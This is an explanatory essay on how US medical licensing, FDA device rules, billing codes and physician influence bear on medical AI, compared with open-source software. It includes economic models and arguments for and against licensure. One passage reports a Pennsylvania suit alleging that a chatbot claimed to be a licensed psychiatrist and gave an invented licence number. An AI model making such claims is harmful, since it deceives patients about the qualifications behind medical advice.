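# Professional Licensing, Physician Lobbying and Liability as Barriers to Medical AI, Compared with Open-Source Software

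## How medicine and open-source software decide what may be used

Medical AI is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as reading a scan, suggesting a diagnosis or renewing a prescription. In most countries the law reserves much of that work for people who hold a licence, a system called licensure. In the United States, physicians have a large say in who gets a licence and what it permits. Ordinary software has no comparable system, so anyone may write a program and put it online. Much of the internet runs on code that its writers gave away.

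People have begun to argue over this contrast as AI systems have improved. Some critics think the medical rules mainly protect physicians' incomes, while defenders say they protect patients. Proposals include licensing AI systems themselves and releasing medical AI openly. The argument is hard to follow without knowing what each rule does, because a program can be lawful to publish but unlawful to use on a patient.

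### The gates in American medicine

A clinical program in the United States may have to satisfy a state medical board, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an insurer, a hospital and, if something goes wrong, a court. No single authority oversees the whole process, and a program that satisfies one of these bodies can still be rejected by the next.

Every US state has a medical practice act, a statute that sets the requirements for practising medicine, and a medical board that licenses and disciplines physicians under it. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is the boards' national association. According to its *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*, board members are typically volunteer physicians and members of the public, and in most cases the governor appoints them. Physicians' licence fees fund the boards, though the legislature usually sets their budgets.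 In Oregon, nine of the 14 board members are physicians, and the state senate must confirm the governor's choices, according to the Oregon Medical Board's *About the Board*.

The influence of public members on state medical boards varies. In *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards*, Wojcieszak (2021) found that public members held at least a quarter of the voting seats on nearly half of the boards, and that more than half of the public members had no measurable medical background. In *Encroachment on the Medical Profession* (2026), the legal and medical scholars Shachar, Baruch and King, who favour self-regulation by physicians, write that the boards "operate largely as an expression of the medical profession".

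To get a licence, a person must complete a four-year medical degree, pass national examinations and work under supervision as a hospital resident. Surgeons and psychiatrists receive the same general licence. Separate professional bodies certify doctors in a specialty, and most hospitals require this certification, though the state does not.

Legislatures wrote these acts for human practitioners. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in California. An AI system therefore may not diagnose or treat a patient, although a physician may use one as a tool.

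Practice acts also forbid unlicensed people to present themselves as physicians, and in May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board used that prohibition to sue Character Technologies, whose platform hosted a chatbot named Emilie described as "Doctor of psychiatry". According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, the board alleges that the chatbot's replies to a state investigator included a claim to a Pennsylvania licence and an invented licence number. The board does not allege an injury or a wrong medical answer, because the false claim is itself an offence under the act. This appears to be the first time a medical board has gone to court over a chatbot under a practice act. The company responds that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. The board was able to sue even though Pennsylvania has no statute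 on AI in health care, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects that any state with a broadly worded practice act could do the same. The case does not address the harder question of when a conversation about someone's symptoms becomes the practice of medicine.

Legislatures and licensing agencies also set each kind of clinician's scope of practice, which is the list of tasks the law lets them perform. It determines, for example, which drugs a nurse practitioner may prescribe and whether a physician must supervise. The LSU Law Center's *Licensure Issues* describes this as partly trade regulation, in which each licensed group tries to widen its own scope, usually at the expense of others. It gives the example that if only physicians may offer acupuncture, traditional healers must affiliate with a physician, and the treatment costs more. An AI system has no scope of practice under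 ordinary state law, so anything it does must fall within a licensed person's scope.

The FDA's concern is with products. It does not license clinicians. A program counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, treatment, prevention, cure or mitigation of disease, and software that the FDA regulates on this ground is medical device software. Because intended use decides the matter, the same calculation can be a device in one product and not in another. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, and a program must meet all of them:

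- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
- It works from medical information, such as a test result, a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that fails any of these remains a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The agency chooses not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk software. Physicians work at the FDA and comment on its proposals, but the agency reserves no seats for the profession. MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in a regulated way.

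A lawful product still needs someone to pay for it. Clinicians bill insurers using CPT, a set of codes owned by the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest association of physicians. The AMA appoints the members of the CPT Editorial Panel, which issues codes for new services. The panel has accepted 43 codes for AI services, compared with one in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Most AI services enter under temporary "Category III" codes, which let the panel and insurers gather data on a new technology. To move to Category I, a service needs evidence of safety and effectiveness in peer-reviewed journals. A code does not oblige any insurer to pay, and a company that charges patients directly does not need one.

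Hospitals add their own approval requirements. A physician needs "privileges" to do particular kinds of work in a hospital, which the hospital grants based on training and reviews by other physicians, as Shachar and colleagues describe. The Joint Commission, an independent accreditation body, sends clinicians to inspect each hospital every 24 to 36 months. Hospitals also decide whether to buy an AI system and which staff may use it, since FDA clearance only permits its sale.

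Malpractice law applies after an injury. If the patient sues, a judge or jury decides whether the physician met the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful physician would have done in the same circumstances. Physicians largely define that standard by testifying as expert witnesses and drawing on guidelines from national medical societies. A physician deciding whether to trust a program has to consider how an expert witness would judge that decision.

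### How open-source software reaches its users

A programmer needs no examination or permit to release a program. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the code exists, and by default nobody else may copy or change it. An open-source licence lifts that restriction by letting anyone use, study, change and share the program's source code, the text in which programmers write it. A medical licence is the state's permission for one person to practise medicine, whereas an open-source licence is the author's permission to everybody else. The author grants it by pasting a standard text into the project. The MIT License, one of the most common, is a few short paragraphs long. Like most open-source licences, it disclaims any warranty, so users accept the program as is.

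Programmers can publish open-source software in minutes on sites such as GitHub, which host code for free and don't check beforehand whether a program does what its author claims. Other programmers may then read the code, report faults and propose corrections. The project's maintainers, the people who run it, accept or refuse each change. They control only their own version, so anyone who disagrees can copy the whole project and continue it separately, which programmers call a fork. A widely used project may have thousands of people looking for faults in it, but a great many small projects are read only by their authors.

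Apple reviews apps before they appear in its App Store, and careful companies test open-source code before they build on it. Each of these private checks covers only one distribution channel or one customer, so a programmer whom Apple rejects can still publish the code elsewhere. Certain software, such as a program written to break into computers, can bring legal penalties, but ordinary code needs no advance approval. Developers release some AI models similarly, as open-weight models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

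### One program in both systems

Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon writing a program that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. The user enters the drug and dose, a recent blood-pressure reading, a kidney test result and any side effects. The program checks these against a published hypertension guideline and the drug's official label, then either renews the prescription or warns the user to see a clinician.

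Writing a medical program breaks no rule in either medicine or open-source software. Once the programmer puts it on GitHub under the MIT License, it is available for use by open-source standards, and anyone can download it immediately. If a stranger notices that the code confuses two drugs with similar names, they can send a correction, which the programmer can accept.

So far, no medical board has grounds to act, because the programmer has not examined anyone, formed a view of anyone's condition or ordered a drug. If the program displays "renew", the patient still can't get a prescription drug that way, because a pharmacist dispenses one only on the order of someone whom the state allows to prescribe. Federal law can apply earlier, because the definition of a device depends on its purpose, with no exception for software that is free. If the project page invites patients to manage their own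 medication with the program, it states a medical purpose.

Next, a physician downloads the program and consults it before renewing prescriptions. California's practice act permits this, but the physician remains responsible for meeting state law, which requires an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason for the drug. The Medical Board of California notes that the examination does not have to be in person, or even in real time, if the standard of care allows an alternative.

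The federal exemption probably covers this use as well. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that gives clinicians current treatment guidelines for hypertension, and the agency treats a single reading of 120/80 as medical information. The program would be a device, however, if it analysed a pattern, such as a stream of readings from a cuff that the patient wore all day, if it concealed how it reached its recommendation, or if it issued one fixed instruction where several treatments were reasonable.

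Now the programmer builds a website and offers the program to patients. Software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, so FDA law applies even if the physician's version was exempt. It is less clear whether the site would be practising medicine under state law if it only told a patient that the reading is in range and suggested asking a doctor for a renewal. The Pennsylvania suit did not raise that question. The board would have a much easier case if the program's name included the title "Dr".

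Once the website starts sending renewals to the pharmacy, licensure applies in full. A prescription is a legal order for a specific person, and under ordinary state law neither the program nor the programmer can issue one. The programmer could arrange for a physician to review and sign each request. In California, the business would then have to leave the clinical judgement to that physician. According to the *State Member Board Briefs*, the state's SB 351 strengthens enforcement against companies that interfere with that judgement. Without a physician, the programmer would need the state to change its rules or grant an exception.

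A clinic running the program unsupervised would meet the same obstacle. A Californian bill, AB 1979, would make this explicit by barring health facilities and physicians' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence, according to the July 2026 version analysed by the Medical Board of California. The clinic would also need a billing code for an insurer to pay for the program as a separate service. If a patient collapsed because a renewed dose was too strong, a court would consider what a careful physician would have done with the renewal request.

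The code has not changed since it was published online, where anyone could read, run or ignore it. Most of the medical rules apply later, when someone uses the code for a particular patient and the patient receives a drug as a result.

### Assistive and autonomous AI

AI is assistive if a clinician reviews each output before it affects a patient, as when a physician signs every renewal. It is autonomous if its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. A clinician may still supervise an autonomous system, for instance by checking a sample of last month's renewals. A review requirement, meaning a rule that a professional must check some or all of a system's cases, can therefore apply to both kinds of AI.

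The AMA uses the same two words slightly differently for its billing codes. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which the CPT panel revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output and adds a class between them, "augmentative". The table shows these classes applied to versions of the blood-pressure program.

| AMA class | What the software produces | What the physician does | Blood-pressure version |
|---|---|---|---|
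| Assistive | Relevant data, with no score and no conclusion | Interprets the data and reports | Picks out past readings from the record |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score | Uses the measure in an assessment | Calculates the patient's risk of a stroke |
| Autonomous, Level I | A specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation | Accepts or rejects it | Recommends renewal and waits for a signature |
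| Autonomous, Level II | An action that will go ahead after notice | Has a reasonable chance to stop it | Alerts the physician, then sends the renewal the next day |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that starts automatically | Oversees results and may intervene | Sends renewals at once |

The AMA counts Level I software as autonomous because it reaches a conclusion without help, but under the legal distinction it is assistive because a physician decides every case. Level II is harder to classify because the renewal goes out whether the physician reads the alert and agrees or never opens it. Level III is autonomous under both definitions.

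Regulators are working with similar scales. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices, which includes an idea for testing the devices in a way loosely modelled on physician training. One of the paper's two measures of risk is independence, which ranges from providing information without directing anyone to acting fully autonomously, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The paper proposes no change of policy. State law remains the tighter limit on the blood-pressure program. Under the Medical Board of California's reading of the practice act, Level I is a physician using a tool, while Level III looks like treatment by something that cannot hold a licence.

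## The case that organised physicians hold AI back

An autonomous program cannot hold a licence, so ordinary American law keeps it from treating patients. Some economists, lawyers and libertarian writers think this benefits physicians. They argue that licensing raises physicians' incomes by limiting their number, and that physicians control the bodies that set the limits. Because AI that replaces physicians would threaten those incomes, these critics expect physicians to press for rules that require a physician's involvement in every case.

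Most of this reasoning is older than medical AI, and the people who developed it had human competitors in mind.

### How licensing limits the number of physicians

The economist Milton Friedman used medicine as his main example in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) because he thought the case for licensing was strongest there, but he still concluded that states should abolish medical licences. He preferred certification, under which the government vouches for people who pass a test but lets anyone else compete with them. Accountancy worked this way in most states, where anyone could keep books for a fee but only those who passed the examination could call themselves certified public accountants. Friedman argued that certification gives patients the information they need and leaves them free to choose someone cheaper.

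Friedman argued that legislatures go further because members of a trade care far more about its rules than their customers do. Barbers have their living at stake, while few other people would travel to the state capital to testify about how barbers are trained. He wrote that the pressure for a licensing law "invariably comes from members of the occupation itself". Members of the occupation then fill the board that enforces the law. Friedman compared the result to a medieval guild, and critics of the medical profession still call it a guild.

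Friedman called the AMA "perhaps the strongest trade union in the United States". When an ordinary union wins higher wages, more people want the jobs than can get them, but the AMA could stop applicants before they began to train. To get a licence, a physician had to graduate from an approved medical school, and almost every state approved exactly the schools on an AMA council's list. During the Depression of the 1930s, the council wrote to the schools, saying they were admitting more students than they could train properly. Within a year or two, every school had cut its intake. Friedman also noted that although physicians fled Germany and Austria after Hitler took power in 1933, the number of foreign-trained physicians admitted to American practice was the same in the five years after that date as in the five years before, because the requirements for foreigners had become much stricter.

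He thought most physicians sincerely wanted high standards and overlooked the patients who would go without care as a result. He did not think they plotted to raise their incomes. "That is not the way it works," he wrote. He told of a colleague who asked a meeting of lawyers whether car makers should have to build every car to the standard of a Cadillac. A lawyer in the audience liked the comparison and replied that the country could not afford anything but Cadillac lawyers. On this account, a radiologist who believes that a specialist should read every scan will support the same rule as one who is worried about fees.

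In the same chapter, Friedman described licensure as the key to the profession's power to restrict "technological and organizational changes" in medicine. His examples were group practices and prepaid plans, in which patients pay a fixed sum in advance. The AMA opposed them, and it had leverage because its council also approved the hospitals where new physicians had to train. One prepaid group in Washington survived by winning an antitrust suit against the AMA. Friedman also complained that practice acts reserved for physicians many tasks that technicians could do perfectly well. Renewing a routine prescription would be an obvious example today.

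The supply figures still fit part of his account. Gottlieb and Nicholson (2026), in *Physician Competition*, report that the US population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, and the population over 64 by 140%. First-year places in MD-granting schools grew by only 34%, and there were 2.3 applicants for each place in 2025. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

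Physicians' organisations still hold many of the controls on entry to the profession. The AMA and the association of medical colleges form the committee that accredits MD schools. A private council sponsored by the AMA and four other health-care bodies accredits the hospital residencies that every new physician must complete. A hospital that wants to train more radiologists needs permission from a committee made up mainly of radiologists. Gottlieb and Nicholson think the strongest sign of restricted entry is that the specialties have had both high pay and a surplus of applicants for decades. Orthopaedic surgeons earned $680,000 on average in 2024, compared with $265,000 to $326,000 for primary care physicians.

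Physicians and the federal government both contributed to the shortage of doctors. In 1981 a government advisory committee predicted a surplus of 145,000 physicians by 2000. Congress responded by ending subsidies to MD schools, and the number of graduates hardly changed until the mid-2000s. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, later capped the number of residents it would subsidise. When forecasters began to predict a shortage, the medical colleges' association called for 30% more medical school places, which a cartel trying to limit the supply of doctors would be unlikely to do.

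Gottlieb and Nicholson also think that physicians have lost some of their power to keep competitors out. Twenty-seven states now let nurse practitioners diagnose and treat patients independently. Insurers have become large enough to resist high prices, and the three biggest private ones cover 123 million people. Primary care physicians earn slightly less than lawyers after adjusting for training and working hours. If scarcity still brings unusual profits, specialists collect most of them, so a radiologist has more to lose from AI than a family doctor.

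The fight over nurse practitioners is the closest precedent for a fight over AI, because in both cases physicians face a cheaper substitute that needs a change in the law. Feldstein and Graboyes (2021), in *Depoliticizing Healthcare Licensure*, call the professions' lobbying over scope of practice costly "turf wars". They contrast this with aviation, where the federal government certifies any pilot who meets published standards and nobody limits how many may qualify. Feldstein has been licensed as both a physician and a pilot. Feldstein and Graboyes propose that states accredit several competing organisations to certify clinicians, in place of a single board.

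### Boards run by the people they regulate

Friedman argued that practitioners control licensing boards, quoting Walter Gellhorn, who wrote in the 1950s that three-quarters of the boards consisted entirely of licence holders. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), the law professor Rebecca Allensworth checked the statutes behind all 1,790 state boards, covering professions from barbers to physicians. For 1,515 of the boards (85%), the law requires active members of the regulated professions to hold a majority of the seats. She thinks practitioners' actual control is wider, because public seats often stay empty and some boards do not let public members vote.

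The leading case on such boards concerns teeth whitening. According to the court's opinions on FindLaw, dentists in North Carolina began to sell the service in the 1990s. By 2003, non-dentists were offering it for less in places such as shopping malls. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. By law, six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Most of the members who served during the dispute had themselves earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

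The board put one of its dentists in charge of an inquiry, and its chief operations officer said the board was "going forth to do battle". From 2006 it sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, many with a warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also suggested that malls evict the whitening businesses. The state's dental practice act did not mention teeth whitening, and the board never made a formal rule on it, which an independent commission would have had to approve. The cheaper businesses still closed because of the letters.

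The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, charged the board with unfairly excluding competitors. The board replied that it was a state agency and that federal antitrust law does not apply to a state's own acts. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. The court held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is exempt from antitrust law only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto them, and not compete in the same market.

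Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the ruling did not question anyone's good faith. He worried that practitioners risked "confusing their own interests with the State's policy goals", which they may do without noticing. Friedman held a similar view of physicians.

Justice Alito, dissenting, accepted that professions have often used licensing to serve themselves. But he pointed out that states had put practitioners on medical and dental boards since before the first federal antitrust law of 1890, and had good reason to. A dental board made up of accountants would have no stake in the price of teeth whitening, but it would know very little about dentistry.

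Under the ruling, a medical board run by practising physicians would risk an antitrust suit if it sent similar letters to an AI company without state supervision. The ruling does not restrict legislatures, so physicians could still persuade one to require a physician's signature on every AI diagnosis. Antitrust law would not apply to that requirement because it would be the state's own policy.

Allensworth later spent four years watching boards at work in Tennessee for her book *The Licensing Racket*. In a Freakonomics Radio interview about it, she discussed her claim that boards have "all the interests and incentives of a private club" along with the police power of the state. But she resists the word "corruption". At the first meeting she attended, the board gave a licence back to a physician who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. None of the board members knew him or had anything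 to gain, but most were physicians and saw someone who had started out much as they had.

She disagrees with Friedman about the remedy. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*, she thinks licensing makes sense for jobs that are dangerous and need professional judgement, including medicine. She would give the decisions to better-resourced boards with more outside members, or to the state government itself.

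Asked about AI in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth gave an example from Tennessee's board for alarm installers. A programmer had built a facial recognition system to help schools and hospitals keep out known sex offenders. The board decided that this was close enough to installing an alarm to need a licence. The programmer said that getting one would have taken months, and that the delay let competitors catch up and ended the business. Allensworth also said that medical boards resisted telemedicine in various ways until the Covid pandemic made that difficult. She blamed this partly on ignorance, saying that board members know their profession well but don't understand how their rules slow down technology.

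### The argument reaches AI

Libertarian writers at the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, applied the old argument to AI in a series of essays in 2026. In *Primary Care Shortages Are Driving Patients to AI*, Gardner and Singer (2026) note that 92 million Americans live in areas short of primary care. They blame much of the shortage on licensing laws, which stop nurse practitioners and others from doing work they are trained to do. They argue that these laws also create demand for AI, because patients who cannot get an appointment ask a chatbot about their symptoms instead.

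Gardner and Singer predict that physicians will ask lawmakers to restrict medical AI unless a licensed clinician oversees it. They write that physicians would call this "patient safety" and that the restrictions would protect the system that caused the shortage. Their essay gives no example of a medical society making such a request.

A second essay, Singer's *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?* (2026), responds to a proposal by surgeons in *JAMA Surgery* that surgeons should lead the governance of AI in the operating room. They had argued that the regulators' idea of "human oversight" means little when a decision takes seconds. Singer agrees that this is a problem, but he thinks surgeons should advise rather than lead, because standards written under their authority would tend to favour established surgeons and slow down new methods. Instead of any central gatekeeper, he wants manufacturers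 to be liable for defects in their systems and surgeons for the decisions they really make. Patients could then decide for themselves whether to accept AI-assisted surgery.

Gardner and Singer also blame the FDA, and they spend more of their argument on it than on physicians. They say its device rules push companies to offer general wellness tips instead of advice specific to the patient. The Cato Institute's sixth essay in the series is about the cost of FDA review. If that cost stops most products, removing physicians' influence would change less than the argument about their income implies.

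Anyone who claims that physicians oppose AI to protect their income also has to explain why they welcome so much of it. Physicians buy a great deal of software, and many are glad to have AI that writes up their notes or measures a tumour.

### A model of support that turns into opposition

In *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (November 2026), Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, three economists at Australian universities, begin their explanation with how physicians earn their money. Under fee-for-service, a radiology practice bills for each chest X-ray that a radiologist interprets and reports. If AI takes the measurements, the radiologist writes the report faster and the practice still bills for it. If AI reports on the X-ray alone, the radiologist has nothing to bill. AI that assists radiologists tends to come first because they can catch its mistakes, whereas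 software needs to be much more accurate before anyone lets it work unchecked.

The model's central quantity is the provider gain, which is how much better or worse off physicians are for each case that moves to AI:

s(q) = B(q) − θx(q)

Here q is the capability of the AI, measured against the difficulty of a typical case. B(q) is the money the practice saves per case because AI helps with the work. A review is a professional's paid interpretation and report, and x(q) is the number of reviews per case the practice loses because AI works alone. The margin on a review, θ, is the fee minus the value of the physician's time. Physicians support wider use of AI when s(q) is positive and oppose it when s(q) is negative.

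To fill in B and x, Fooken and colleagues assume that the difficulty of X-rays follows a bell curve:

B(q) = bΦ(q) and x(q) = eΦ(q − δ)

Φ (phi) gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point, so Φ(q) is the share of X-rays easy enough for AI to help with, which is half when q = 0. AI needs extra capability, δ (delta), to report an X-ray alone, so it can handle only the smaller share Φ(q − δ) by itself. b is the saving on each X-ray that AI helps with, and e is the number of paid reviews per case that AI will displace once it is good enough for every case. The practice is assumed to run the AI service itself, so it keeps the saving b even when no radiologist is involved.

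In their example, b = 1/4, e = 1, δ = 1 and θ = 1/2, with money measured in units of the fee for one review. If the fee is $20, the radiologist's time costs $10, the margin is the other $10, and help from AI saves $5. The table shows what happens to the practice as the AI improves.

| Capability q | X-rays AI can help with | X-rays AI can report alone | Savings B | Lost margin θx | Gain s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
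| −1 | 16% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | 0.11 | 0.06 | +0.05 |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 0.24 | 0.42 | −0.18 |
| Very high | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

A small improvement in the AI helps the practice as long as the extra savings exceed the extra margin lost. The extra savings for each additional review that AI displaces are (b/e) × exp(δ²/2 − δq), or ¼ × exp(½ − q) in the example. These savings shrink as q rises, and the practice's gain peaks when they have fallen to θ, or ½, at q = ½ − ln 2, about −0.19. Each improvement beyond that point reduces the gain, though physicians are still better off than they were without AI. The gain reaches zero near q = 0.69, and beyond that they oppose AI. With perfect AI, the practice saves $5 on every X-ray but loses a $10 margin, so it is worse off by $5, or 0.25 of the fee.

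Physicians oppose AI only if the income at stake, θe, is greater than the savings, b. Opposition comes sooner if the AI displaces more reviews, and later if it saves a lot of time or stays an assistant for longer. Radiologists could indefinitely support software that measures the heart on an X-ray, but they would soon stop supporting software that clears normal X-rays without them. However, autonomous AI need not displace much income. Medicare already pays for an AI eye examination that detects diabetic damage without a physician's review. If most of the people who get it would otherwise have had no examination, eye doctors lose few fees.

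### What patients lose

Physicians' opposition matters only if it changes a decision. In the model, a payer such as Medicare or a private insurer chooses a, the share of cases in which it covers care with AI instead of the older kind of care. Physicians influence the payer through lobbying, advisory posts and public statements. U(a, q) is the value of AI to patients, measured as the monetary value of health gains minus the cost of care, which patients pay through taxes and premiums. The payer weights this value by λ (lambda) relative to physicians' gain, so a low λ means that physicians have a lot of influence.

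Suppose first that an independent body sets the review requirement at whatever level is best for patients. The payer then chooses a to make a × s(q) + λU(a, q) as large as possible. At the best choice, adding one more case makes no difference to the total, so s(q) + λUₐ = 0, where Uₐ is the value to patients of that additional case. Rearranging gives:

Uₐ = −s(q)/λ

A payer that cared only about patients would extend AI until one more case was worth nothing to patients, at Uₐ = 0. Once s(q) is negative, the actual payer stops while Uₐ is still positive. The result is under-adoption, in which AI goes unused in cases where it would have benefited patients. Because s(q) keeps falling as AI improves, the value lost on the next case keeps growing.

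For chest X-rays at q = 2, with the other values from Fooken and colleagues' example (including λ = 3/4), the payer stops extending AI when using it for one more X-ray would still be worth about $4.70 to patients, on a $20 fee. It covers AI for 40% of X-rays, although 52% would be best for patients. With worse software, at q = −0.19, where physicians gain most, the payer covers AI for more X-rays, about 47%, although 44% would be best.

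Now let the same payer set the review requirement as well. Write t for the number of reviews per AI case above the patients' optimum. Each one earns physicians θ. The cost to patients is ct²/2, where c measures how quickly their loss grows as the requirement moves away from the best level. For each case, the payer weighs a gain of θt against a cost of λct²/2. The balance is greatest when θ − λct = 0, which gives:

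t = θ/(λc)

When c = 4, this is 1/6, or one unnecessary report for every six X-rays that AI reads. At q = 2, patients would want a radiologist to report on about 16 of every 100 AI-read X-rays, and the rule would require 33. Some of the additional reports catch a mistake, but on average they are worth less to patients than they cost.

The payer has a reason to prefer requiring extra physician reports to paying physicians off directly. In the example, the extra reports bring physicians about $1.67 per AI-read X-ray but cost patients only about $1.11, because a second look has some medical value. A direct payment of $1.67 would cost patients the full amount, and voters would notice it more easily. The extra reports also soften physicians' opposition, so under-adoption starts at about q = 1.01 instead of 0.69. In the example, patients are still better off when an independent body sets the review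 requirement. That could change if physicians' opposition were strong enough to hold adoption below half of the best level.

### Predictions and weak points

Fooken and colleagues draw three predictions from the model:

- For AI of a given capability that brings given savings, physicians who earn a fee per review should oppose autonomous AI more strongly than those on a salary or a fixed payment per case.
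- Under fee-for-service, review requirements should exceed what is best for patients, and by more where physicians' organisations have greater influence over the payer.
- Physicians' influence should favour assistive AI over autonomous AI, relative to what each is worth to patients, even when autonomous AI would benefit them.

A salary can reverse the incentive. In the model, salaried physicians spend time on each additional review but earn no fee for it, so they push for fewer reviews than patients need. Danish hospital doctors, for example, are salaried and lose no reading fee when AI reports a normal chest X-ray.

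The model uses illustrative numbers, not new data, and the paper states that it does not attribute motives to any particular decision. The results depend on who keeps the savings. If hospitals keep everything that AI earns by working alone, and only the physicians are organised, opposition begins at about q = 0.07, when the AI is barely better than at the halfway point. This may matter in the United States, where health systems employ 55% of physicians by Gottlieb and Nicholson's count. Much would depend on whether those physicians' pay rises with the number of scans they read.

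Physicians are the only organised lobby in the model. In reality, AI companies and hospitals also lobby payers and may want fewer reviews, and large insurers have their own reasons to resist paying for them. The claim that the gap keeps widening also depends on the assumption that physicians gain or lose the same amount on every kind of case. If better AI spreads quickly to harder cases, where it still needs a physician's help, the gap can narrow.

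Resistance to autonomous AI can also have causes unrelated to fees. Fooken and colleagues note that AI may perform differently from one hospital to the next, and that malpractice law tends to favour a physician who follows the usual standard of care over one who follows a machine. They include caution about uncertain performance in the right level of review, and count only reviews beyond that level as excessive. Nobody can observe that level directly, so their model cannot be used to determine whether a rule that a radiologist must sign every report is a concession to radiologists or a sensible precaution. Studies of what happens to patients when physicians supervise less, and records of medical societies' lobbying, are better evidence.

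## The case that licensing and physician oversight protect patients

Physicians' organisations defend licensure and review requirements as protection for people who cannot tell good care from bad. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the classic version of this argument in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), a year after Friedman called for states to abolish medical licences.

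### Why patients cannot judge for themselves

Someone who buys stale bread notices and tries another baker. Arrow pointed out that patients can seldom learn this way, because nobody can try out an operation beforehand and a person may have a serious illness only once. Even the result often doesn't show whether the care was good, since some patients recover without help and others die despite excellent care. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, for example, so a patient on the wrong dose can feel fine for years.

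The physician knows far more than the patient about what a treatment may do, and both know it. Arrow argued that patients therefore have to rely on trust, and that society expects physicians to put the patient's needs ahead of a sale. He saw strict requirements for entering the profession as another way to reduce patients' uncertainty about the care they were buying. He found this explanation more plausible than the theory that physicians had restricted entry to raise their incomes. He accepted that established physicians benefited, but thought the public would not have supported the restrictions without a deeper reason.

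A state can license physicians, certify them and let uncertified practitioners compete with them, as Friedman wanted, or do nothing. Arrow thought the decision should depend on how hard it is for people to choose unaided and how much harm their mistakes do. He did not claim that licensure was better than every alternative, and he noted that licensing laws keep cheaper grades of care off the market.

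Arrow's case still applies even though chatbots give patients much of the knowledge that only physicians used to have. A patient who could not judge a physician's advice cannot judge a chatbot's any better, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one, so the patient now has to trust the company that built the chatbot.

### What a licensed clinician adds

Medical mistakes are often harder to undo than faults in a photo app, which its maker can correct the day after complaints arrive. ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood-pressure drugs, can injure a fetus, and correcting the program that renewed the prescription would not help the child. A faulty rule in a popular program would also affect every patient who met its conditions, not just the patients of one physician with a bad habit. Defenders of review therefore want someone to check the decision before the patient takes the drug.

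A clinician may also notice something the patient didn't mention. ACE inhibitors, for example, often cause a dry cough. A patient who blames it on a cold will tell a renewal program that there are no side effects, but a physician in the same room will hear the coughing. Software can ask about coughs, but it still depends on what patients have noticed and are willing to admit.

Some recent evidence suggests that AI is weaker when a case is still unclear. Researchers tested 21 leading language models on 29 standardised written cases in an April 2026 *JAMA Network Open* study, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026). The models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Physicians use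 that list to decide what to rule out first. Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, would trust AI with visit notes and billing but wants much closer scrutiny before it renews medications. Results on written cases don't establish how the models would do with real patients, and newer models may do better.

A licence also makes a particular person answerable. Physicians must keep patients' information confidential, obtain their consent and not abandon them during treatment. A medical board can suspend a physician who fails in these duties, and hospitals must check a federal database of disciplinary actions and malpractice payments before they grant privileges. An AI company can be sued, but its engineers hold no licence that a board could suspend. This part of the argument depends on how well boards discipline physicians, however, and Allensworth watched one board give a licence back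 to a physician who had traded drugs for sex.

### The Flexner report

The profession's best historical example of higher standards is the early 20th-century reform of American medical schools. The AMA set up a council on medical education in 1904. The council soon concluded that many schools were poor and asked the Carnegie Foundation for an outside study. The foundation hired Abraham Flexner, an educator with no medical training, who visited all 155 schools in the United States and Canada.

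Flexner's *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910) found that physicians owned many of the medical schools where they taught. These schools depended on students' fees, so the owners lost money when they turned away a weak applicant. Laboratories were often bare, and students at some schools hardly saw a patient. Only 16 of the schools required two years of college before entry. Flexner wanted to keep 31 schools and model them on Johns Hopkins, where students worked in laboratories and on hospital wards.

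The number of American medical schools fell from 131 in 1910 to 85 in 1920. The surviving schools had stronger ties to universities and hospitals, and their graduates had studied far more science. Defenders of licensure see this as an example of Arrow's argument. In their view, patients could not tell graduates of good schools from graduates of bad ones, and states solved the problem by refusing to license graduates of the bad schools.

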